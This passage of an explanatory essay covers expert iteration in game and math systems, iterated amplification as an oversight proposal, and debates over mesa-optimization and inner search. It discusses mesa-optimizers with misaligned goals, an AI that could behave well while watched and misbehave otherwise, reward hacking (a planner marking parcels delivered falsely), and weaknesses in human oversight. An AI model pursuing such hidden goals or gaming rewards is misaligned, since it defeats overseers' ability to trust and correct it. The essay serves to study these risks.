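The same month, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft reported a loop that did keep improving. *rStar-Math* used a policy model and an evaluator, each with 7 billion parameters, and 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. Each step of a solution consists of a sentence of explanation and some Python code, and the search discards the step if the code fails to run. This removes some bad steps before the search reaches a final answer, although code that runs can still be wrong.

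The evaluator learns from comparisons. After many simulations, steps that often led to correct answers have high scores and steps that rarely did have low ones. These scores are too noisy to rank two good steps reliably, but accurate enough to separate good steps from bad ones. So the researchers picked two of the best and two of the worst continuations of the same partial solution, and trained the evaluator only to score the good ones higher.

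A much larger model, with 236 billion parameters, generated the solutions for the first round, and the small models generated their own after that. The table shows scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. For the search columns, the evaluator chose the best of 8 solutions for MATH and the best of 16 for the AIME.

| Round | MATH, policy alone | MATH, with search | AIME, policy alone | AIME, with search |
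|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | – | 0% | – |
| 1 | 69.6% | 75.2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 73.6% | 86.6% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | 75.8% | 87.0% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 78.4% | 89.4% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

As in Hex, the final apprentice without search beat the first-round expert, which used search. But the search improved even more, mostly because of a better evaluator. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round policy and upgraded only the evaluator, its MATH score with search rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. This supports DeepSeek's diagnosis that the value model is the bottleneck.

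Guan and colleagues also found that tree search produced better training data than filtering. They trained the same starting model on two correct solutions per problem, chosen in different ways. The model scored 78.4% on MATH when trained on solutions from the tree search. It scored 73.4% when trained on the best of 32 independent attempts, as ranked by another trained model, and 72.4% when trained on randomly chosen correct solutions.

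It is less clear why this loop worked when DeepSeek's didn't. Training on comparisons can explain only a little of the difference, because an evaluator trained to predict the noisy scores directly still reached 88.2% with search. The code checks and the restriction to problems with short, known answers probably made the search easier, but the two projects differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

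### Search written out as text

In all these systems, a separate program runs the search, and the model learns from the solutions the program finds. A board-game network can't learn much more than the search's results, because it must give its answer in one forward pass. A language model runs a new pass for every token and can read what it has already written, so it can learn to carry out the search itself, including the attempts that fail.

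Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. In shortened form, the search goes like this:

```
2 × 5 = 10     left: 3, 10
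    3 + 10 = 13    no
    10 − 3 = 7     no
go back
2 × 3 = 6      left: 5, 6
    5 + 6 = 11     no
    6 − 5 = 1      no
go back
2 + 3 = 5      left: 5, 5
    5 + 5 = 10     solved
```

The first line reaches 10 but leaves the 3 unused. The solution alone has two lines, 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10, and a model trained only on it would have to get the first step right immediately, as Crasmaru's network did in the factoring game. A model trained on the full record can start with 2 × 5, find that it fails, and try something else.

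Gandhi and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on searches that simple hand-written solvers produced for the number game Countdown. It was 25% more accurate than models trained only on the best path. After further training, the models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the hand-written solvers could solve. The models therefore did more than copy the solvers, although Countdown is a small game and they were trained on nothing else.

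The written record also keeps the reasons for rejecting a move, which AlphaGo Zero's visit counts leave out.

But writing out the search doesn't amortize it, because the model has to write out a new search for each problem. Two numbers can give at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). Three numbers allow up to 108 complete calculations, four allow 3,888 and five allow 233,280. A model that wrote down every branch would soon run out of space, so it still needs to choose well which branch to try first. It makes that choice within forward passes, which again raises the earlier question about heuristics and look-ahead.

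Later projects used the same idea with stronger searches. Molfetta and colleagues describe ASTRO, by Joongwon Kim and others (2025), as training a model on tree searches written out in ordinary language, with reflection and backtracking. They also cite *Mastering board games by external and internal planning with language models* (John Schultz and others, 2025), which compares external planning, where a conventional tree search calls the language model, with internal planning, where the model generates the search itself. An external program keeps exact visit counts and tracks every branch, but a programmer has to decide in advance what counts as a step. A model that writes its own search can adjust the size of its steps, but it may miscopy a position or fail to return to a line it had set aside.

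### Lessons from board games for mathematics

In September 2026, Molfetta and colleagues tested whether search records from board games could improve a language model's general reasoning. They trained MuZero-style programs on four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, and had them run 50 search simulations per move. Another program turned each search into a short explanation, and the language model learned from these explanations without seeing the full trees. Each explanation compared the chosen move with at most one alternative and followed at most one reply by the opponent. The program replayed every line it described and discarded any record whose chosen move failed.

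The researchers used this material in two ways. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the explanations. In the second, called *on-policy self-distillation*, the model wrote its own answer while a frozen copy of it, which was given the explanation, supplied probabilities for each next token. The model then trained to match those probabilities. Like DAgger, this method corrects the model in situations that its own outputs lead to.

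They also included a control in which a simple rule-following bot supplied the moves and explanations, with no search behind them, and the second training method stayed the same. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without previous training as an assistant:

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks | Wins in 15 new games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% | 65.0% |
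| Reproducing the search explanations | 30.3 | 20% | 34.9% |
| Self-distillation, rule-following bot | 33.9 | 35% | 70.1% |
| Self-distillation, search | 36.6 | 45% | 75.1% |

The mathematics gain is striking because the training contained only board games. But the control achieved more than three quarters of it, and two thirds of the gain in wins, without any search. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than search, such as practice at reasoning briefly and answering in the required format. A base model has the most to learn from such practice, which would explain why the other models gained so little in mathematics. Qwen3-8B rose from 74.9 to 75.0 with its reasoning mode on and from 48.3 to 51.4 with it off, compared with 51.0 for the control with it off. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2.

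For the smallest model, search accounts for at most the remaining 2.7 points in mathematics and 10 points in win rate. Both differences could be partly noise. Across runs with different settings, such as the learning rate, the mathematics average ranged from 31.5 to 36.6, excluding one run that collapsed. The model's win rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 games per condition. If so, 45% against 35% is nine wins against seven. Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode provides better evidence for search. It won 53.7% of the new games before training, 55.8% after training on the bot, and 62.7% after training on search, with almost no change in mathematics.

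## The same loop as a safety proposal: iterated amplification

The loops described so far all rely on a check outside the network to tell good results from bad ones, such as the rules of Go, an answer key or Lean's proof checker. No such check exists for a question like which of two transport systems a city should build. In October 2017, the month DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that a similar loop might be a safe way to train AI systems to answer such questions.

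Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and Christiano worried that nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero suggested another route, because its network learns by imitating an improved version of itself. If developers could improve an assistant while keeping its good intentions intact, they could repeat the step until the assistant was very capable. Letting a well-meaning assistant think for longer might improve it in this way. Christiano didn't think tree search would do so in the real world, because it pursues whatever goal it has, including a slightly wrong one.

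The proposal became known as *iterated amplification*, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Its parts match AlphaGo Zero's, with one exception:

| AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|
| The current network | The current assistant |
| Tree search, which runs the network on many positions | A person who puts sub-questions to many copies of the assistant (amplification) |
| Training the network to match the search | Training the next assistant to match the person's final answers (distillation) |
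| The result of the game | No counterpart |

### Two rounds on one question

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives comparing two transit designs as an example. Suppose the designs are a tram line and a set of bus lanes, and we want to know which costs less over 30 years. The figures below are made up.

1. *First round.* The first assistant has learned from a person working alone and can answer only simple questions. To estimate what the tram would cost to build, the person asks one copy how long the line is (12 km) and another what similar lines have cost (£40 million per km), then multiplies to get £480 million. From many examples like this, a second assistant learns to estimate building and running costs in one step.
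2. *Second round.* The person now takes on the original question and asks copies of the second assistant for four figures. The tram costs £480 million to build and £10 million a year to run, and the buses cost £150 million and £25 million. Over 30 years that makes £780 million for the tram and £900 million for the buses, so the person answers that the tram is cheaper. A third assistant learns to make such comparisons directly.

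In a third round, the question "which design is better?" could be split into sub-questions about total cost, usefulness and risks. If each question is split into four, an answer after ten rounds stands in for about a million small pieces of work, although nobody ever runs the full tree.

The last step of the second round also involves a value judgement. A person who gives running costs half as much weight because they come later gets £630 million for the tram and £525 million for the buses, and picks the buses. The assistant learns how much the future matters from how people combine the figures, so nobody has to write it down. Christiano and colleagues hope that an assistant will learn what people want in this way as it becomes more competent.

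### The claim that has to survive each round

The safety argument is an induction. Call an assistant trustworthy if it is trying to do what the person wants. Then three things have to hold:

- The first assistant is trustworthy.
- If an assistant is trustworthy, a person working with copies of it forms a system that is also trustworthy, and more capable than one copy.
- An assistant trained to imitate that system is trustworthy too.

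The argument for iterated amplification has a structure similar to that of the policy improvement theorem, but its second and third steps are unproven assumptions about people and about machine learning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, criticized the second step in 2018. He argued that if thousands of kind people each carry out one instruction of a computer program that none of them understands, their kindness has no effect on what the program does. A large tree of assistants might work the same way, with no assistant understanding the plan well enough to object. Yudkowsky also doubted that the tree would be capable enough. He asked how assistants who each work for one day, long enough to learn algebra, could together invent an advanced optimization method that requires a real understanding of calculus.

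Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts can add up to an untrustworthy whole, but argued that this happens because something in the system is optimizing for the wrong thing. He aimed to combine assistants in ways that add ability without adding such optimization. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be split into pieces, and he wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

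### Five algorithmic tasks

The 2018 paper ran the whole loop on five problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person:

| Question | How the program splits it | Splitting decisions collected |
|---|---|---|
| Where does an item end up after *k* repeats of the same shuffle? | Ask where half the repeats take it, then ask again from there | 7,000 |
| What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | Look up the definition and ask for the values it uses | 6,000 |
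| Which label belongs to the group containing this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| How far is it from one point to another in a network of one-way links? | Ask for the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| What do all the entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, ask for each total, and add them | 10,000 |

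A second network learned to imitate how the program split questions, so the program was needed less. The assistant, a transformer, began with random answers. It first learned to answer questions that need no splitting, then ones that need a single split, and so on. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as its accuracy improved.

The assistant learned all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than a network trained on correct answers, and used about twice the computation per question. That network needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of splitting decisions in the table. This difference would matter a great deal if it carried over to people, because human time is expensive.

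The trained assistant doesn't have to work through the splits itself. Christiano and colleagues expected that it might solve a task in a completely different way, perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole, but they didn't examine how it worked. They also said that a program that always splits correctly can't show whether people can split interesting questions.

### Can people split the work?

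*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an early attempt to find out. In 2018, Goldhaber, Evans and colleagues had 103 programmers work on mathematical programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes and only the notes and code left by earlier players. They started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players were inexperienced and spread across many problems, so this is weak evidence against splitting work in general, but it shows that passing work on adds overhead. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document.

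The non-profit Ought (2020) tested whether people can check an argument when each of them sees only one step. An expert read a film review and made a true or false claim about it, backed by sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps, and the claim passed only if every step did.

Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the best settings, the method passed 11 of 49 claims, and 10 of those were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and with other reasonable settings only 60% of the passed claims were true. One false claim described a film's activists as high-school students. The reviewer had called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, and the evidence for their real age was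 scattered across the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim. I think the basic difficulty with splitting is that some errors are visible only to someone who has the whole text.

Language models can now both split questions and answer them. EleutherAI, a research group, found early signs of promise with GPT-3, which could do some arithmetic tasks only when they were broken into pieces. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested harder questions. GPT-5-mini split the questions it was least sure of, people answered the sub-questions it had low confidence in, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual research, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science. These figures come from only 122 questions across eight datasets. On the long texts, the model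 passed 0.5% of the sub-questions to people, so people can't have contributed much to that gain.

Splitting the task into sub-questions didn't help at all with detecting deception by an AI system. Given a suspicious conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving honestly. This is a serious failure for a safety method, although a better prompt might fix it.

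Christiano and colleagues had argued that splitting a task among copies of an assistant doesn't need to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the next assistant has something to learn. Copies can also work one after another. Human organizations outperform individuals even though they have to manage careers and rivalries, which copies don't have. This answers the complaint that relays are slow, but it doesn't help when the pieces leave out what matters. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) accepts that splitting by humans is hard to scale and proposes training an AI system to do it.

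### Imperfect copies and compounding errors

The third step of the induction requires a faithful copy, and game-playing networks suggest that distillation may not produce one. Leela's network misses some winning sacrifices that its search almost always finds. An assistant could similarly match the person's answers on ordinary questions but not on unusual ones, or turn out to be a mesa-optimizer with aims of its own. Yudkowsky added that an exact imitation of a person is harder to build than a system that outperforms one.

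Christiano didn't rely on exact imitation. In his plan, the amplified system is always a little smarter than the assistant in training, so it can inspect the assistant's reasoning and look for situations in which the assistant would behave badly. He called both tasks hard problems. In 2017 he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for state-of-the-art systems at "perhaps as high as 50%". Ofer, a commenter on his post, expected the safety restrictions to add a lot of time, and gave only a 30% chance that a generally capable system built this way would take at most ten times as long as an unrestricted one.

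Small errors can also add up. In the shuffle task, each split needs two correct answers from the level below. If training adds an independent error rate $\epsilon$ at every level, the accuracy after $d$ levels is

$$a_d=(1-\epsilon)^{2^d-1}.$$

With a 1% error rate, accuracy is 73% after five levels and nearly zero after ten, while with a 0.01% error rate it is still 90% after ten. Real training should do better, because random mistakes partly cancel out when a network learns from many examples, and a person can reject sub-answers that contradict each other. A mistake that every copy makes is harder to catch. In the relay experiment, one wrong line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people.

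Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether flaws grow over many rounds of training models on their predecessors' outputs. They first gave models traits such as superstition or contempt for people. When they restarted from the original model each round and trained it to imitate the last model's text, the traits mostly persisted or faded, growing in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. When they instead continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers, the traits often grew until they were extreme. These results favour distillation by plain imitation, although imitation can still preserve flaws, and the experiments did not include a person splitting up questions between rounds, as iterated amplification does.

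### No referee

The missing entry in the table is the result of the game. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that in Go someone eventually wins, which keeps the network's predictions tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Those experiments showed that the loop can be stable without a reward. But they used a program that split every question correctly and always got the right answer when it looked up a basic fact, so it grounded the training much more reliably than a person would.

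A third commenter suggested that iterated amplification has an anchor too, because at the bottom of the tree a person answers without help. Steiner replied that this gives less information than Go does, where even a game of random moves produces a winner. But even with a winner in every game, KataGo's self-play seldom exposed its misjudgment of rings, because both players made the same error. Copies of one assistant will also tend to make the same mistakes. If they all underestimate the cost of tram lines, the comparisons that use that figure will agree with each other but still be wrong.

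Christiano's answer was that people, even with little time each, will eventually converge on good enough answers. That depends on people keeping their own judgement while they work with the assistant, and Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found signs that they don't. They compared people working alone with people who reviewed a question that Google's Gemini had split up and partly answered. People with help were slightly more accurate overall, at 64.5% against 62.5%, but much less accurate on the questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, at 21.8% against 36.2%. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and Gemini had often filled in nearly all the sub-answers, leaving people less to do than in Christiano's proposal. Still, human judgement matters most in a training loop on the questions the model gets wrong, and an assistant trained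 on the combined answers would learn more of Gemini's mistakes.

Nobody in these studies with people trained a next assistant. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the methods proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers hope to improve oversight through *debate*, a related method in which AI systems argue for competing answers and a person judges. They base this hope mainly on debate's theoretical properties. Debate also relies on human judgement, but each side has a reason to point out the other's errors, which copies of a cooperative assistant lack. Shi and colleagues suggest two changes that would suit either method: asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's, and giving them evidence without a verdict.

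## What arguments about AI risk can take from these systems

Iterated amplification would go badly wrong if training produced an assistant with aims of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard account of this worry. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Achieving a result well isn't enough to meet this definition. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

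Training searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. If the resulting network also searches through options, such as plans, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the standard it uses to choose is its *mesa-objective*. Developers don't write the mesa-objective. Training selects it for earning good scores, so it may match the developers' objective only in situations like those in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red would earn the same reward if it learned to reach red things instead. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, it might then navigate skillfully to the chairs. This is more worrying than an agent that gets lost, because the agent can still navigate well in the new situation but uses that skill to pursue the wrong goal.

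As Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP in 2021, training scores can't distinguish a mesa-optimizer from a set of heuristics that behaves the same way in training. Predictions about which one developers will get therefore have to rest on what training tends to produce.

### Why chess and Go seemed to need inner search

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues assume that good performance takes a certain amount of selection, which can happen in training or when the model runs. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a model than on running it. This favours selection in training, which produces finely tuned heuristics. But training has to divide its computation among all the situations the model might meet, while a search at run time works only on the present one.

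They put this into a simple model. Measure selection in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies $P$ bits, there are $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy, and producing a network that can apply $x$ bits of its own in each situation costs $f(x)$ bits. Each situation then gets

$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. Take $P$ = 1,000,000 and $f(x)=1{,}000x$, figures chosen only for illustration. With 100 situations, a network without inner search gets 10,000 bits for each, and a network with 10 bits of inner search gets 9,910. With a million situations, the totals are 1 and about 11. Inner search pays off once there are more than 1,000 situations.

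Chess and Go have vastly more positions than that, and the best programs in 2019 all relied on a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that these games might be solvable only with search at run time, so an ordinary network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In an online discussion, Hubinger said he suspected that AlphaZero's network already did some search and would have to do more to match the full program.

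Later evidence supports a weaker version of this. Leela's network looks ahead in some tactical positions, but researchers have found nothing inside it that resembles a search through hundreds of positions. The ChessBench transformer solved nearly all of its test puzzles, few of which it had seen in training. One lesson about forks is useful in millions of chess positions, so each position clearly doesn't need a completely different policy. The relevant $N$ is therefore much smaller than the number of positions, which makes heuristics more attractive.

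Another participant in the discussion went further and argued that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. On this view, a larger network trained in the same way might stop doing anything like a tree search. A third participant replied with a game in which heuristics seem useless. The game starts with a random string. Each turn, the player adds an A or a B, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no known pattern to exploit. The player wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns. A player who can't calculate hashes wins about half the time, while one who tests ten random sequences of moves in advance finds a winning one 99.9% of the time.

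Few practical tasks are as patternless as this, though the factoring game that Crasmaru's raw network failed at comes close. Researchers could test the prediction about larger networks by checking chess networks of increasing size for look-ahead. The nearest evidence comes from language models, where Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected that memory lasting from step to step would favour inner search and that a limit on computing time would discourage it. The game networks fit this pattern, since the Sokoban network, which has a memory and repeats its layers, plans much further ahead than Leela's. The games are so different, though, that this is only suggestive.

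Another suggestion is that a hand-written tree search around a network might reduce the benefit of learning one inside it. I think this argument is weak for expert iteration. The policy loss compares the network's raw output with the search's answer, so it penalises every mistake, including those the search would later correct. Any inner calculation that helps predict the search's answer lowers the loss, whether or not a search will run later. Leela's network learned some look-ahead even though it was trained for use inside a search.

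### The dispute over compactness

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that a preference for compression could lead networks to learn inner search. A path-finding procedure is much shorter than a list of every turn in a long maze, so if training favours simple networks, it may favour ones that search.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replied that a short program can still need a lot of computation. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, which can take practically forever. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is valuable. A neural network instead has a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each, and any it uses to examine bad candidates is unavailable for improving its policy. Vendrov therefore expected training to favour heuristics,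 or something that people have no good intuitions about, except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding a way through random mazes.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, argues that listing and scoring candidates is only the crudest form of search. A person planning a trip to the grocery store first finds a free slot in their calendar, because that rules out most plans, and then chooses a store near where they will be, rather than comparing a thousand complete trips. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that accepts any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for it.

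Such a search can be efficient because it can produce its own heuristics. In a maze, for example, it can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a guide. These heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, so they can be reused for many goals. A search also breaks problems into smaller ones, and if it accepts any goal, it can call itself on each of them. Wentworth thinks this would favour one reusable procedure that takes the goal as an input.

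Vendrov accepted that general ways of producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect inner search, but thought the argument from smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and not to transformers. Vendrov also still rejected the argument from compactness, arguing that training favours networks with small weights rather than short descriptions.

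The Sokoban network is recurrent, and its puzzles are close to Vendrov's exception. It builds a plan by extending paths from both ends and pruning the ones that fail, which is closer to Wentworth's description than to scoring a list of complete plans. Leela's network is a transformer whose look-ahead is short, specialised and mixed with heuristics that can override it. Vendrov's title is therefore too strong, but the prediction about transformers was fairly accurate. The kind of search that would matter most for risk is a procedure that accepts a wide range of goals, and neither network is known to contain one.

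Part of this dispute is about what "search" means. *Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers don't really know what search is beyond the familiar examples. By Vendrov's definition, a process is more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so following two lines of play hardly counts as search. Wentworth's definition would include a process that evaluates very few candidates if it could plan for many different goals.

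### What amortization implies about goals

Millidge's distinction between direct and amortized optimization avoids some of this difficulty because it classifies systems by where their answers come from. Millidge argues that as computation becomes unlimited, a direct optimizer finds the best solution according to its objective, even if that objective is flawed, while an amortized optimizer becomes a perfect model of the solutions in its training data. If those solutions contain little that is harmful, more computation should make the amortized optimizer safer.

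A direct optimizer uses its objective whenever it acts, whereas an amortized one repeats and generalizes behaviour that earned reward in training, without using the reward again. Millidge argues that developers of a direct optimizer have to get the objective right, while developers of an amortized one can also shape its behaviour by choosing the training data.

This is a good description of distillation from a fixed teacher. In ChessBench, the researchers had all of Stockfish's answers before training began and could have removed any they disliked. But in expert iteration, a direct optimizer generates the data, and it keeps getting stronger. Each AlphaGo Zero network may have stayed close to its training data, but that data went from random moves to superhuman play over millions of games, too many for anyone to check by hand. A commenter on Millidge's post similarly argued that, in training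 with unlimited computation, the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would find eventually enter the amortized system's data, and that removing them could be as hard as controlling the direct optimizer.

Millidge also expected an amortized system's behaviour in new situations to improve predictably with scale. Another commenter doubted that progress on familiar data is much of a guide to performance on unfamiliar data. The Go experiments support that doubt, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attack as its ordinary play improved.

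### Pursuing a target without searching

Everyone discussed so far treats search as the main source of danger. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argued that this leaves out a large class of effective systems. *Selection* means trying out candidates, scoring them and keeping the best, as training does with network parameters. *Control* means acting in the world, where each action changes what is possible next and cannot be undone. A thermostat is a simple controller, and a guided missile is a more capable one. A missile may use a model of its target's movements but calculate its course from a formula. Such a missile pursues its target without comparing alternative courses, so it isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

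A chess program is a controller during the game, because it can't take moves back, but it uses selection to choose each move. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents at some point before they contain a search. A controller without a search might be severely misaligned, though it couldn't explicitly plan to behave well while its developers were watching and misbehave once they stopped. Demski offered this cautiously, since nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be sure.

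A raw Go network chooses each move in a single pass, without tree search, yet it steers the game towards a win over more than a hundred moves. AlphaGo Zero's raw network was nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui. Even if such a network did not look ahead within any single pass, it would still be pursuing a win capably over the course of the game.

KataGo lost most of its games to the cyclic attack even with 10 million simulations per move. Its search found moves that were rated highly by its own estimates but were bad in the actual game. An argument that infers real-world power from the amount of search must therefore also assume that the system's predictions remain accurate in the situations that matter.

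Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's late layers often override a solution that look-ahead helped to find, which is some evidence that look-ahead isn't sufficient for a coherent objective.

### Is AlphaGo a consequentialist?

In these debates, a *consequentialist* is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it predicts. *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) uses AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol to illustrate what a strong consequentialist would look like. Professionals thought the early games were close because AlphaGo didn't have a large visible lead. They had assumed that a stronger player would take more territory, but AlphaGo was maximizing its chance of winning, and half a point is enough to win. Yudkowsky calls this an *unforeseen maximum*.

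Yudkowsky also argued that once a program is strong enough, people can no longer explain its moves by its habits. Observers used to remark that an early chess program moved its queen too often. With a modern program, a human observer can only assume that it chose a move because the move leads to a win, as if it had checked the result with a time machine.

AlphaGo then lost the fourth game after some strange moves, and Yudkowsky added a note that this partly invalidated the argument. He wrote that the program might be "superhuman with bugs", and that a few more years would show whether stronger programs were different. Years later, KataGo, a stronger program, still had such a bug. Someone who knew about the cyclic attack could predict that KataGo would neglect its ring of stones, a forecast that should be impossible against Yudkowsky's ideal player. "It plays whatever wins" describes these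 programs well in normal games but not in unusual ones, and arguments about risk are often about unusual situations.

Whether AlphaGo is a consequentialist depends on which part of it we mean. The full program qualifies because it compares predicted outcomes and picks the move that leads to the best one. But its search covers only board positions reachable under the rules of Go, so it can't consider distracting Lee Sedol or preventing someone from switching it off. Yudkowsky thought it probably had no model of people. Programmers wrote the search, so people don't usually call AlphaGo a mesa-optimizer, a term for optimization that arises in training.

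In one online discussion, a reader of the AlphaGo paper called the policy network an "adaptation executor", meaning that it repeats what has worked before. The reader was surprised that adding one strengthened the tree search, a consequentialist in the sense that it chooses moves by their predicted outcomes. The network most likely helps by narrowing down where to look, since the search has limited time.

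In another discussion, a participant doubted that AlphaGo's network contained its own planner, because the program already had a search and the architecture seemed too simple, but conceded that training a value network to predict the results of games played with search made an internal planner more likely. As with the policy, the outer search doesn't remove the incentive to learn planning inside the network. The architecture is a better reason for doubt, because the good evidence of look-ahead comes from Leela's transformer, while AlphaGo's networks were convolutional. Haoxing Du found a ladder mechanism in a similar convolutional network, but it might not involve look-ahead.

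AlphaGo shows that adding a hand-written search to a trained network can make it far stronger, which gives developers a good reason to build such systems. It doesn't show that training a network will produce a consequentialist when nobody has programmed one.

### Four properties that matter for risk

The table below separates four properties that arguments about risk often treat as one. The first column describes a distilled policy that relies on heuristics. A raw network that looks ahead, as Leela's does, belongs in the second column.

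| Property | Distilled policy using heuristics | Network with learned look-ahead | Network inside a search program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares outcomes when choosing | No, although its training targets came from such comparisons | Partly: the Sokoban network selects between routes, but in Leela's network a true comparison is unproven | Yes, using estimates that can be wrong |
| Finds strategies people didn't foresee | It can reproduce and adapt strategies found in training | Yes, within the range of its look-ahead | Yes, including ones absent from training |
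| Has a goal that could be swapped for another | No, it needs retraining | Only narrowly: the Sokoban network can plan for new target squares | Yes in principle, though its network still favours the old goal |
| Improves with more computing time | No | Not in Leela's fixed pass, but slightly in the Sokoban network | Yes, often greatly, but slowly where the network has a blind spot |

"Unforeseen" can mean new to people or new to the system. A policy without look-ahead can surprise its developers with a strategy that the search found during training, because they won't have read millions of games. It can also adapt that strategy to positions it has never seen. It probably can't work out a strategy that depends on a long, unfamiliar sequence of moves. Discovering a strategy can take far more computation than using it, as with the cyclic attack, which people could copy once a trained adversary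 had found it.

The difference in goals is easiest to see in the noughts-and-crosses position from the first section, with X to move:

```
X  O  .
O  .  .
X  .  .
```

Suppose we want X to lose while O still tries to win. If a program searches to the end of the game, we only have to reverse its scores for X's wins and losses. It will then avoid the centre, because an X there blocks every line O could still complete. A policy trained on the ordinary game will keep taking the centre, because "try to win" isn't stored anywhere we can simply edit.

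A Go program is between these extremes. A programmer could reverse the scores in its search, but its policy would keep directing simulations towards moves that were good under the original scores, and its value estimates would still be based on both players trying to win. The program would probably pursue the new goal badly until somebody retrained the network. Wentworth mentions retargeting a system's inner search as a possible way to align it. That would require a network whose goal can be separated from its other knowledge, and neither Leela's network nor the Sokoban one is known to have a goal that can be separated in this way.

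A language model that writes out a search can use as many forward passes as its developers allow, and it can read a new goal from the prompt. Millidge distinguished mesa-optimizers that form within one pass from those that form across several, with text carrying information between passes. Limits on a single pass are therefore poor evidence about what a reasoning model can do over thousands of them.

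### Why removing the search isn't enough

Suppose a delivery company plans routes with a search that maximizes the number of parcels marked as delivered. The search finds that drivers can mark a parcel as delivered without leaving the van. The company then distills the search's plans into a fast network and switches the search off. The network produces plans with the same trick, without considering alternatives. Switching off the search leaves the tricks the network has already learned in place, although it makes the network less likely to discover new ones.

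Vendrov doubted that AlphaZero's policy network searches, but thought it might still generalize badly in similar ways because it learns to imitate the outcome of a search. Imitation can also add new errors. A search may recommend a drastic action in one rare situation after checking the conditions that justify it, and its apprentice may then recommend the same action in any situation that looks similar.

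Anyone who has a raw network's weights and a way to predict the results of actions can also add search back, since expert iteration produces networks that are meant to guide a search. Search makes AlphaGo Zero much stronger than its raw network without changing a parameter. Search can also be added to language models to some extent, and one commenter on Millidge's post expected people to build direct optimizers around them with programs like AutoGPT, which call a model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. A safety test of a single answer doesn't cover a system that generates a thousand answers and acts on the one with the highest score.

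### Why training on a search isn't proof of danger

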